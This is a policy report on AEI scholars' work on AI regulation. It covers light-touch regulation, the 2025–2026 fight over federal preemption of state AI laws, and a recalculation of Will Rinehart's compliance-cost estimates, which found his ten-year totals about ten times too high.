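# The American Enterprise Institute's work on AI regulation

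## AEI's technology scholars and the idea of light-touch regulation

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is a public policy think tank in Washington, D.C. According to HeinOnline's *American Enterprise Institute*, it began in 1938 to spread public understanding of "free, competitive enterprise". Its scholars write on economics, foreign policy, health and education, and several write about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. Most of these scholars favor light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and markets before adding new rules. They disagree on some large questions, notably about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

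None of this is an AEI position on AI, because AEI "takes no institutional positions". Its scholars' testimony to Congress opens with a notice to that effect. Its spokesperson, Keller (2023), wrote that scholars are free "to disagree with management and each other". AEI is also a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which restricts lobbying. In a passage that appears in *American Enterprise Institute (AEI)*, a profile by the campaign group DeSmog, the institute describes itself as generally barred from trying to influence legislation, and adds that individual scholars often argue for or against particular bills. The restriction is looser than that wording suggests, because such charities may lobby as long as lobbying is not a substantial part of what they do.

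AEI's home for technology policy is the Center for Technology, Science, and Energy, directed by M. Anthony Mills, a senior fellow who, according to AEI, studies how scientific expertise fits with democratic government. AEI describes the center as a "humane alternative" in science and technology policy, rooted in a "center-right tradition" and serving human freedom and dignity. The center promises to address worries about emerging technology "without falling into populism and doomerism"; "doomerism" is a dismissive name for the belief that technology is heading for catastrophe. This language suggests the range of opinion from which the center is likely to recruit, though it doesn't commit anyone to a position on a bill.

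### The scholars

Will Rinehart works on the political economy of technology. An undated contributor note on PYMNTS, a payments-news site, lists him as a senior fellow whose subjects include diagnostic testing, agency guidance, AI regulation and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. Before AEI he worked at Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity, the American Action Forum and TechFreedom, according to the podcast biography *Will Rinehart*. He has estimated what state AI laws would cost businesses.

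Shane Tews is a nonresident senior fellow, a title usually held by scholars who have other jobs. *No Password Required*, a podcast from the law firm Carlton Fields, lists her subjects as cybersecurity, privacy, AI and internet governance. She is also president of Logan Circle Strategies, a technology and policy advisory firm, and previously spent years at Verisign, which runs the .com registry. *Shane Tews*, an undated biography from Constituting America, describes her as chair of the board of TechFreedom, where Rinehart once worked.

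John Bailey, also a nonresident senior fellow, covers AI in education and the workforce and has lately turned to frontier models. AEI published his *Regulating the Frontier* on October 22, 2026. He is a former White House domestic policy adviser. The ASU+GSV Summit's profile, *John Bailey*, describes him as an adviser to investors, the Walton Family Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Trustible.ai, which sells software for managing AI compliance.

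Bronwyn Howell, a New Zealand scholar of regulation and telecommunications, has written for AEI on AI rules and risk. James Pethokoukis, who wrote *The Conservative Futurist* (2023), covers economic growth and argues for faster technological progress.

### Who pays

AEI says it receives support from individuals, foundations and corporations, but none from any government. Donors who give $25,000 become members of its National Council and are invited to exclusive gatherings. Its donation page does not name any donors.

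Two technology companies disclose support for AEI that the institute's page leaves out. Google includes AEI in its 2025 list of the organizations that receive the "most substantial contributions" from its US policy team. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* lists AEI among the groups that the company's Public Policy Office paid $10,000 or more that year. Amazon says it may disagree with some of a recipient's positions, but expects its support to "help advance policy objectives aligned with our interests".

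Neither company states the amount or purpose of its funding for AEI, so the lists don't show how much the money matters to the institute or whether any of it supports the work on AI. Both lists are long and include market-friendly groups such as the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom, as well as the Center for American Progress and Public Knowledge, which often want stricter rules for technology companies. An organization's presence on them is therefore a poor guide to what its scholars will argue. Outside work can also give scholars incentives to favor regulation as well as to oppose it. A company such as Trustible.ai, for example, plausibly gains customers when AI rules multiply.

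### What light-touch regulation means

The idea of light-touch regulation predates the debate over AI. In 1997 the Clinton administration's *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce* called for the private sector to lead on the internet and for any necessary laws to be minimal, predictable and simple. Supporters of a light touch for AI point to the industry that grew up under that policy, while critics say Congress failed to protect online privacy in the same years.

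For AI, light-touch regulation means relying first on existing law, markets and voluntary standards, and adding new rules only for specific, demonstrated harms. This approach does not exempt AI companies from liability. Laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products still apply to companies that use AI, and legislatures can pass new statutes once there is evidence of harm.

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, another Washington think tank, calls his principle "permissionless innovation." In his 2014 book of that name, he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with most problems as they arise. In testimony to a House subcommittee, he warned that American AI developers risk "getting squeezed" between European regulation and what he calls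 the "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates. His principle overlaps with light-touch regulation but concerns only whether a firm needs permission before it launches a product. A country could let firms launch freely and then punish their mistakes severely, and a light-touch regulator could accept a licensing rule for one well-documented hazard.

The precautionary approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, or at least lightens the burden on the regulator. Its mild form, which governments endorsed for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its strong form bars the release of a product until its maker has shown it to be safe. Much of the dispute over AI concerns harms that would be grave but have not yet happened, and a rule that waits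 for proof of harm may come too late to prevent them. Light-touch advocates answer that people can imagine endless harms, while guarding against them has immediate costs.

### A hiring tool as a test case

Software that ranks job applicants is a good test of the definition. It is an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or assists decisions about people. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already forbids discrimination in hiring, whether a manager or a program ranks the applicants, and it covers some practices that are neutral on their face. Suppose the software passes 60% of men and 40% of women. The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's, below the four-fifths threshold that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rough sign of adverse impact. If a rejected applicant proves adverse impact in court, the employer must show that the ranking is job-related and consistent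 with business necessity. Even then, the applicant can win by identifying a less discriminatory method that the employer refused to use.

The software's maker may also be liable. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems run by the software company Workday and got none of them. He sued Workday, and in 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join his age-discrimination claim.

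Market pressure does less to correct errors in hiring tools, because the errors fall on applicants rather than on the employers who buy the tools. A vendor can keep its customers happy even if its tool rejects good candidates, since the employers never meet them. Voluntary standards exist, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, but no general federal law requires private employers to follow it.

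The light-touch answer therefore depends heavily on enforcement, which is its weak point. Applicants seldom learn that a program rejected them, let alone how it treated everyone else. In April 2025, President Trump also told federal agencies to give low priority to cases that rest on unequal outcomes without proof of intent. Private suits like Mobley's remain possible, but a scholar who argues that existing law covers hiring software still needs to explain who will bring the cases.

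If studies showed that applicants could not enforce their rights because they did not know about the software, a light-touch legislator could support a duty to tell them and nothing more. New York City has gone further since 2023 by requiring an independent bias audit before an employer may use many such tools. The European Union's AI Act is closer to precaution, since it classes recruitment software as high-risk and places duties on its makers before they can sell it. Permissionless innovation would let Workday sell its software without prior approval and would not settle how much the company should pay if Mobley is right, whereas he would have no case if there were no regulation at all.

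### Washington against the states, 2025 to 2026

The states were the first to legislate on AI. In 2025, legislators introduced AI bills in all 50 states, and 38 states adopted around 100 measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Companies complained of a "patchwork", the critics' word for differing state AI laws that a single company must follow at once. Many of them wanted preemption, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject.

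House Republicans tried this in May 2025 with the moratorium, a clause in their budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. A group of startup founders, Meraz, Gaitan and colleagues (2025), wrote to the House subcommittee in support. They called a moratorium "an opportunity for a reset" and hoped Congress would use the time to write clear national standards. The House passed the budget bill by a single vote. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium. That count overstates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the clause's chief backer in the Senate, voted to strike it after a compromise collapsed.

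President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with laws identified as burdensome risked losing some federal broadband money. Such an order binds federal agencies but cannot by itself repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has made this argument and has contested every federal preemption move since. In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress to override state AI laws it considered unduly burdensome but leave states some authority, including over the protection of children.

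Six months after the order, Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reported for the Associated Press that states were "increasingly" regulating AI. After governors vetoed or otherwise derailed broad bills, including some on bias, state lawmakers turned to narrower ones on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. By October, California, New York and Illinois all had laws on frontier models.

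Congress meanwhile produced several drafts. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released one that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is narrower than the moratorium, since it would block laws "targeting the development of AI models", and it would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A state law on employers' use of hiring software would therefore probably survive. The draft would also extend a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). One safety group complained that the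 plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Senate negotiators were working on a much stricter bill than the House draft. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that the Senate text would put a duty of care on AI companies, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and let the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. The moratorium had combined preemption with light-touch regulation, but the Senate text combined preemption with stricter federal rules.

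As of December 2026, there is still no comprehensive federal AI law, and state laws stand unless a court blocks them. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and its unpassed bills will lapse. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that members of the next Congress have an appetite for "heavy-handed" rules. Any bill would also have to survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers a light touch, and Londono sees that standoff as an opening for a modest law.

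### Telling influence from agreement

Much of what the White House has asked for since 2025 resembles what several AEI scholars recommend. Three tests help to determine whether the scholars had any influence on it: access, citation and adoption.

Access means that policymakers heard the scholar, through testimony, briefings or a seat on an official body. Bailey clearly had access. He testified to a Senate committee on October 9, 2025, in *AI and the Future of Learning*, and according to a speaker's biography in JFF's *Horizons* (2025), he was on Virginia's AI task force and regularly briefed members of Congress. The testimony is a public record, but the evidence for the briefings is a biography of the kind speakers usually supply themselves. Even good evidence of access shows only that a scholar had an opportunity to persuade, since committees often choose witnesses because they know roughly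 what those witnesses will say.

Citation, in which a legislator, an agency or another witness names and uses a scholar's work, is stronger evidence of influence. Where the citation appears also matters. A figure that an agency uses in its own cost analysis has had more influence than one that a senator reads out to support a vote already decided.

Adoption is the hardest standard to meet. A proposal has to appear in law, and the scholar must have published it before the official text existed. It also has to be distinctive enough that the drafters could not easily have taken it from someone else. An acknowledgment from a drafter would be nearly conclusive.

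Agreement alone meets none of these. Thierer and the startup founders also argued against state mandates to the same House subcommittee, and industry lobbyists were active too. Amazon alone spent about $17.73 million on federal lobbying in 2025, across all subjects. The moratorium might well have reached the House floor in the same words even if AEI's scholars had said nothing. Republican legislators and market-minded scholars share convictions that predate AI, so they can reach the same policy separately, and sometimes a scholar endorses a plan the White House has already announced. Influence can also be overlooked. A scholar who talks a committee out of a bad clause may leave no public trace, and a bill's defeat does not prove that its supporters were ignored.

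## What state AI laws would cost: Will Rinehart's estimates

Part of the case for light-touch regulation is that stricter rules cost too much. In three articles from 2025, Will Rinehart estimated the compliance cost of California's privacy rules, a federal reporting rule, New York's RAISE Act on frontier models, and AB 1018, a California bill on automated decision systems. Compliance cost is what a firm spends on staff time, advice and audits to obey a rule. Rinehart shows enough of his working for a reader to redo the main calculations, and doing so reveals that his ten-year totals for California's rules are about ten times too high.

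### From hours to a ten-year cost

The basic method is standard in regulatory economics. An analyst estimates how many hours a firm needs to comply, then multiplies them by an hourly wage and the number of firms. The analyst repeats this for later years, when compliance usually costs less, and converts ten years of costs into a present value, which is their total worth today after discounting later years. At the 2% rate Rinehart uses, a bill of $1,000 due in ten years counts as about $820.

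Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, took his starting figures from *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024), an official study for the California Privacy Protection Agency that estimated the cost of the state's draft privacy rules. One part of the draft required businesses to assess the risks before handling personal information in ways that could seriously harm privacy. Another required businesses that used automated decision systems for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, to tell consumers beforehand and let them opt out.

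After talking to people in the industry, the economists estimated that risk assessments would take each firm 120 hours in the first year. They valued an hour at $56.40, the simple average of the rates for office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61), which brought the cost to $6,768 a firm. California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, so if all of them had to do an assessment, the first year would cost $354 million. The economists did not know how many would have to, so they also calculated the cost if 25% or 50% did ($89 million and $177 million) and averaged the three results to get $207 million. They expected each later year to cost 15% to 30% of that, or $31 to $62 million.

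The automated-decision figures have less evidence behind them. The economists based them on their "own understanding" of the rules and on the estimates industry experts had given for other provisions. They assumed each firm would need 240 to 360 hours of a programmer's time at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810. After the same averaging, they estimated a total cost of $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year.

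Rinehart disliked the averaging. He argued that if a rule is meant for every business, the top estimate should assume that every business complies. His preferred figures are based on that assumption and the official wages. But these rules applied only to firms that handled data in risky ways or used software for significant decisions, so other firms had nothing to assess. He also made an estimate at market rates, reasonably noting that small firms often hire outside help. That estimate used a crowdsourced rate of $395 an hour for front-end engineers, or more than $800,000 for a full working year.

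### Language models as compliance officers

Rinehart also doubted the official estimates of hours. He cited a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which examined 200 federal paperwork estimates and found large errors, including one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. As an alternative, he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at a regulated company and asked each how many hours the work would take.

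| First-year hours per firm | Official | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California automated-decision rules | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–640 | 480–730 |
| Federal reporting rule | 333 | 280 | 1,140 | 380 |

The official estimate for California's risk assessments was 120 hours, while Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. The gap was proportionally larger for later years. The official study implied 18 to 36 hours a year, compared with 40 to 150 from ChatGPT and 150 to 240 from Claude and Grok.

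The federal rule came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and never took effect. It would have made companies with very powerful models or computing clusters report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total across at most 15 companies, and Rinehart divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company. That is the lowest figure the bureau's estimate allows. With five companies, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's answer. Three trade groups had told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low, although their members had an interest in saying so.

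Rinehart concluded that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. That is true of the later years, but ChatGPT's first-year estimates were below the official figure for the federal rule and mostly below the one for automated decisions. By September he described the same results more cautiously, writing that the models were "usually close" on the first year and much higher afterwards.

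### The ten-year totals

The error comes in the last step. For risk assessments, the official figures are $207 million in the first year and $31 to $62 million in each of the next nine. At a 2% discount rate, their present value is about $0.45 to $0.70 billion, but Rinehart's article gives $4.4 to $7 billion. The discount rate can't explain the gap, because the undiscounted ten-year total is only $0.49 to $0.77 billion.

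A single firm would pay $6,768 in the first year and then $1,015 to $2,030 a year, or about $15,000 to $23,000 over the decade in present value. The official average assumes about 30,500 firms. For their costs to total even $4.4 billion, each would have to spend about $144,000.

The other totals are too high by about the same factor. The recalculated column below is this report's own, not Rinehart's or the state's. It applies a 2% rate to ten years of costs, using the hours and wages Rinehart reports and the midpoint of 300 hours for automated decisions.

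| Ten-year present value | As published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, official average | $4.4–7.0 billion | $0.45–0.70 billion |
| Risk assessments, every firm, official wages | $7.6–12.0 billion | $0.77–1.20 billion |
| Risk assessments, every firm, Claude's and Grok's hours | $47.3–74.1 billion | $4.7–7.3 billion |
| Automated decisions, official average | $18–28 billion | $1.8–2.8 billion |
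| Automated decisions, every firm, official wages | $31–49 billion | $3.1–4.8 billion |
| Automated decisions, every firm, market wages (highest) | $210 billion | $21 billion |

Such a regular pattern suggests a single spreadsheet error. The agency's own total also suggests a mistake. The agency estimated that the whole draft package would cost $9.725 billion over ten years, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). That total includes cybersecurity audits, the most expensive part in the first year. Rinehart's published figure for automated decisions alone is two to three times as much. His article still carried the same totals in July 2026, sixteen months after he published it.

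The same error affects every row, so it doesn't change the ratios between the estimates. Rinehart wrote that Claude's and Grok's cost estimates for risk assessments were ten times the official ones, but the models' totals are based on every firm complying, while the official average is based on 58% complying. If the same number of firms is used for both, the models' estimates are about six times as high.

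### How far to trust the simulated officers

Rinehart called all the estimates "heroic", described the models' answers as a "gut check", and said they could not be definitive. He did not compare them with real firms. He took encouragement from a 2024 experiment by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 real people, used language models to simulate them, and measured how well the simulations matched them. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers were not based on interviews, and there were no real people to check them against. Agreement among the models adds little support for the estimates, since the models learned from much of the same text and could share the same mistakes.

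The final California rules also cast doubt on the models' high figures for later years. Businesses must review a risk assessment at least once every three years and may use one assessment for a comparable set of activities, according to Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*. They must also file some information each year. An ordinary firm seems unlikely to spend 150 to 240 hours a year on these tasks, though the models' estimates were based on an earlier and stricter draft.

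### The RAISE Act

In June 2025 Rinehart applied the method to New York's RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for developers of frontier models. In Rinehart (2025), *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, the models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He described the first-year work as "effectively requiring a full-time employee".

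That is a small burden for the companies concerned. The bill applied to models that cost at least $100 million to train. Even at $250 an hour, the highest wage any model produced in his later study, 2,810 hours would cost about $700,000, less than 1% of the cost of training one such model. In *RTFB*, the blogger thezvi thought the bill was "bending over backwards" to avoid imposing substantial costs. Rinehart made a stronger point when he took the wide range of answers as a sign that nobody could predict what the law would require. Estimates of paperwork hours also leave out what could be the largest cost, having to hold back a model because a regulator might consider it unreasonably risky.

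*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a published answer from Claude, gives an idea of how such estimates are made. It has no named author, but its upper figures, 2,800 hours in the first year and 1,600 in each later year, are close to the top of Rinehart's ranges. The first-year estimate includes 300 to 400 hours for outside audits and 200 to 250 for protecting whistleblowers. The items don't add up to the stated totals. Those for the first year sum to 1,900 to 2,600 hours, but the stated total is 2,100 to 2,800. Those for later years sum to 800 to 1,115 hours a year, but the stated total is 1,200 to 1,600.

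New York has since changed the law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It appears to drop the yearly outside audit. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, calls such an audit the most distinctive feature of Illinois's law and describes New York's law as close to California's, apart from faster incident reports and more detailed safety plans. Rinehart therefore estimated hours for a more demanding bill than the one New York enacted.

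### AB 1018

AB 1018 would have reached far more businesses. The July 2025 version covered software that helps make decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and many other matters. Developers would have had to assess the software's effects every year and, from 2030, submit to outside audits. People affected by a decision would have had a right to an explanation, an appeal and, in many cases, the option of a human decision.

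In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) put this version to four models, adding Google's Gemini, and left the hourly wages up to each model. Gemini used $150 to $250, while Grok used $65 to $70, although the mix of staff it listed averages $79.50. The models also listed the kinds of business the bill would affect, from 19 for Gemini to 92 for Claude, and Rinehart matched these to state business counts. He published the conversations and marked where the models had miscalculated.

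Rinehart estimated that compliance would cost a firm between $620,000 and $8.3 million over ten years, with most estimates between $2 million and $6 million. He put the cost to the whole economy at "billions to low trillions" of dollars, even if only 5% of businesses had to comply.

The top ten-year figure, $8.3 million, is hard to reconcile with Rinehart's own first-year costs. The highest of those was Claude's estimate of $132,000 for a developer, with annual costs nearly doubling once audits began. Even if a developer paid twice the first-year cost, $264,000, in each of the ten years, the total would be about $2.4 million when discounted at 2%. Reaching $8.3 million would take about $924,000 a year. Another tenfold error would explain the difference, since $830,000 is plausible for a firm with those costs, but the first-year figures can't prove it. If there was such an error, most firms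 would face $200,000 to $600,000 over the decade. Rinehart imagined a community bank giving up automated credit scoring rather than spending $3 million on compliance, but the bank might well keep it if compliance cost $300,000 over ten years.

Rinehart also acknowledged that his economy-wide results were "sure to be higher than actual impact". The state's data did not let him count specific types of business, so he often had to count a whole industry instead.

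The state provided better evidence that the bill would have been expensive. Rinehart quoted a legislative analysis estimating that the bill could cost state agencies a total of "hundreds of millions of dollars annually". The University of California's health system expected to spend $42 million initially and about $24 million a year afterwards. The State Water Board warned that the definition of an automated decision system could cover Excel workbooks. Agencies know what software they use, though they have reasons to estimate high when a bill would give them work without funding.

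### What became of the bill and the rules

On September 12, 2025, three days after Rinehart's article, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan put AB 1018 on hold until the next year. Her office said in its *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) that the delay was to allow more time for talks with interested parties and the governor's office. LAist reported that the bill had more than 70 opponents by then.

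The bill came back in August 2026 in a much lighter form. OCBC, a business group that still opposed it, says in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated after spending the 2025 session* (2026) that the amendments removed the requirements for developers' impact assessments and outside audits. Several duties now applied only when a decision went against someone. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) shows that the last text, dated August 28, expressly excluded spreadsheets. The Senate did not pass the bill before the session ended, and the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists it as dead.

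California did enact a narrower law for employers, SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), the bill proposed to stop employers from relying solely on automated decision systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

The agency also narrowed the privacy rules before they became final. In May 2025 it published a revised draft that it expected to cut first-year costs by 64%, and the cost of the automated-decision provisions by 83%, according to Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025). Its ten-year cost estimate for the whole package fell to $4.835 billion, and the agency adopted that version. Businesses that use automated-decision software for significant decisions must still give notice beforehand, honor opt-outs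 and answer requests for information, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) explains. Those duties begin on January 1, 2027, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*.

Both retreats followed Rinehart's articles and went in the direction he wanted, but that isn't enough to meet the tests of influence. No legislator or official appears to have cited his figures, though a mention in a hearing or a staff memo would be easy to miss. The agency had its own cost study, and Bauer-Kahan faced plenty of other opponents. A state board had also made the point about spreadsheets before Rinehart repeated it.

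### The missing benefits

Rinehart estimated only costs, and he accepted that they might be justified. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected its draft rules to benefit businesses by $1.5 billion in 2027 and by an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years, all from less cybercrime. It found no reliable way to quantify the benefits to consumers, such as more privacy and less discrimination. For the final rules, officials projected benefits of $282 billion over ten years, according to IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules*.

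These forecasts deserve at least as much suspicion as Rinehart's. The 2024 average implies about $190 billion over a decade, so the projected benefits grew by nearly half while the rules became weaker. Those benefits also come largely from the cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, so the forecasts are little help in judging whether the automated-decision rules are worth $1.8 to $2.8 billion, or the much smaller cost of the final version. That would take evidence on how many people the software wrongly turns down for jobs or loans, and how many of them would get a better result from an opt-out or an appeal.

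### Whether AI will make compliance cheaper

All of Rinehart's estimates assume that people do the compliance work at today's wages. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, argue that AI systems will take over much of it. Such systems could test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, compile and file reports, and train staff. They say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, but O'Keefe and Frazier agree that compliance can be very expensive, noting that California once put the initial cost of its main privacy law at about $55 billion. But a ten-year projection that ignores falling costs could be badly wrong. They cite the Obama administration's Clean Power Plan, which proved much cheaper to meet than officials had forecast, largely because renewable energy became cheaper.

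Their main proposal is an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can do enough of the compliance work to bring the cost below a set level. This would help small firms most, since a startup can't spread the cost of a compliance department over large revenues. It would also protect them if the technology arrived late, which is a real possibility. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes the algorithms for automating compliance as an "uncrystallized" field of research and is still proposing goals and a benchmark for them.

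Some costs would remain no matter how good the software became. O'Keefe and Frazier give the example of a rule that makes developers wait six months before releasing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The 2025 version of AB 1018 had a similar feature, because people who opted out of an automated decision were asking for a human to decide instead. Using a trigger would also require someone to measure what compliance costs at real companies. So far, California has relied on its economists' assumptions, and Rinehart has relied on chatbots.

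## Who should regulate AI, and whether to regulate models or their uses

Supporters of preemption argue that Congress should set one rule for AI because AI services cross state lines and differing state rules can make companies pay fixed compliance costs in several states at once, which hurts small firms most. Rinehart's cost estimates bear on the claims about repeated costs and small firms. Scholars at other market-minded think tanks have supplied much of the rest of the argument.

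### The case for preemption

The first premise is plainly true, since a chatbot running on servers in Oregon can answer a user in Ohio. In *The Regulatory State(s)* (2026), a Hoover Institution podcast episode, the Hoover economist Patrick McLaughlin calls the danger "the 50-state tollbooth problem" and compares it to shipping on the Rhine in medieval Germany. Each lord along a river can set a toll that looks reasonable by itself, but the tolls together stop the boats.

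Thierer is more worried about the largest states. In his House testimony he counted almost 50 pending AI measures in California and more than 130 in New York. He argued that states cannot serve as laboratories when one or two of them effectively set the rules for everyone.

But states regulate plenty of business that crosses state lines. They are the main regulators of insurance, for example. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. Congress can override state AI laws, but the first premise doesn't show that it should.

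The argument depends more on the second premise. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that experience with other digital technologies has shown a patchwork to be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". FREOPP, a think tank that favors market-based policy, counts 24 AI-related laws that California enacted in its 2024 and 2025 sessions, each with its own definitions and penalties. Texas has a separate framework.

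The cost of complying with several states' laws depends on how much the laws differ. Suppose ten states each pass a law that costs a firm $20,000 to obey. If the laws have nothing in common, the firm pays $200,000, which is 10% of revenue for a startup earning $2 million and 0.02% for a company earning $1 billion. If the work for the first state covers most of what the others require, and each additional state adds only $5,000, the total is $65,000. If the laws match, the total is close to $20,000. Rinehart estimated the cost of each law separately, so his figures don't show how much an additional state would add.

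The number of bills is even less informative. Supporters of preemption often cite 1,000 state AI bills, but the vast majority are "not worthy of concern", according to *What's up with the States?* in Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of former White House adviser Dean Ball. Some would merely require an agency to write a report.

The states have largely agreed on how to regulate frontier models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are.

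That would confirm Thierer's fear that a few states will govern the country, but it would also weaken the complaint about a patchwork, since the more completely companies follow California's rules everywhere, the less differences between states affect them. Agreement may not last. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Governor Newsom proposed a much stronger law on November 18. It would give California emergency power to shut down AI systems, set baseline safety standards, require outside oversight and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own successors.

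The third premise, that small firms suffer most, is truer of some laws than others. A fixed cost is a larger share of a small firm's revenue, as the example shows. But the main duties in California's frontier law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A startup that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't have to write a safety framework, though it may pay slightly more for the model. The premise is stronger for laws on chatbots or hiring software, which can apply directly to small firms.

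### Overriding state law and replacing it

Even if all three premises hold, they support a uniform rule without settling how strict it should be. They also don't justify removing state rules without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Firms would save money, but people harmed by AI would lose whatever protection the state laws gave them.

The Great American AI Act, a House draft of June 2026, offered a replacement. It would have required an independent third party to assess frontier developers, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it "net-negative as written". A federal rule that handled catastrophic risk well could still do more harm than good if it also removed state laws on unrelated problems.

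Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, would allow much less preemption. It would limit preemption to matters closely tied to national security, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. States would keep their full authority until Congress had put a strong framework into effect, and obeying federal rules would not protect a company from claims under state law.

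The draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill has no clause making its ban on state rules depend on these federal duties, so the ban could survive even if a court struck down the reporting requirements, perhaps as compelled speech. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends the ban if the duties are struck down.

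### Models or uses

A national rule must also specify what it regulates. Rules on models put duties on the few companies that build them, while rules on uses cover the banks, hospitals and employers that apply them.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (December 4, 2026), Howell argued that managing risk in every industry that uses AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models. AI applications are already widely used and bring vulnerabilities as well as opportunities, and she thinks nobody should expect frontier developers to handle the risks alone.

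Developers and the companies that use their models know different things, which supports her view. A developer can test whether its model will help someone write malicious code. But if a bank connects the model to its payment system and stops asking a clerk to approve transfers, the developer may not know, whereas the bank does and its regulator can find out.

However, rules on uses can burden far more firms than rules on models. California's privacy law alone covers more than 50,000 businesses, while only a handful of companies train frontier models. Howell's emphasis therefore leads to lighter regulation only if existing laws and regulators provide most of the oversight. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) prefers by default to apply existing law within each industry and says he is cautious about new rules.

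Existing industry regulators can't cover every AI risk. A criminal could steal a model, or a developer could lose control of one it is using internally, without involving a hospital, a bank or any other regulated business. Howell's claim that the two kinds of risk are equally important is compatible with rules on both.

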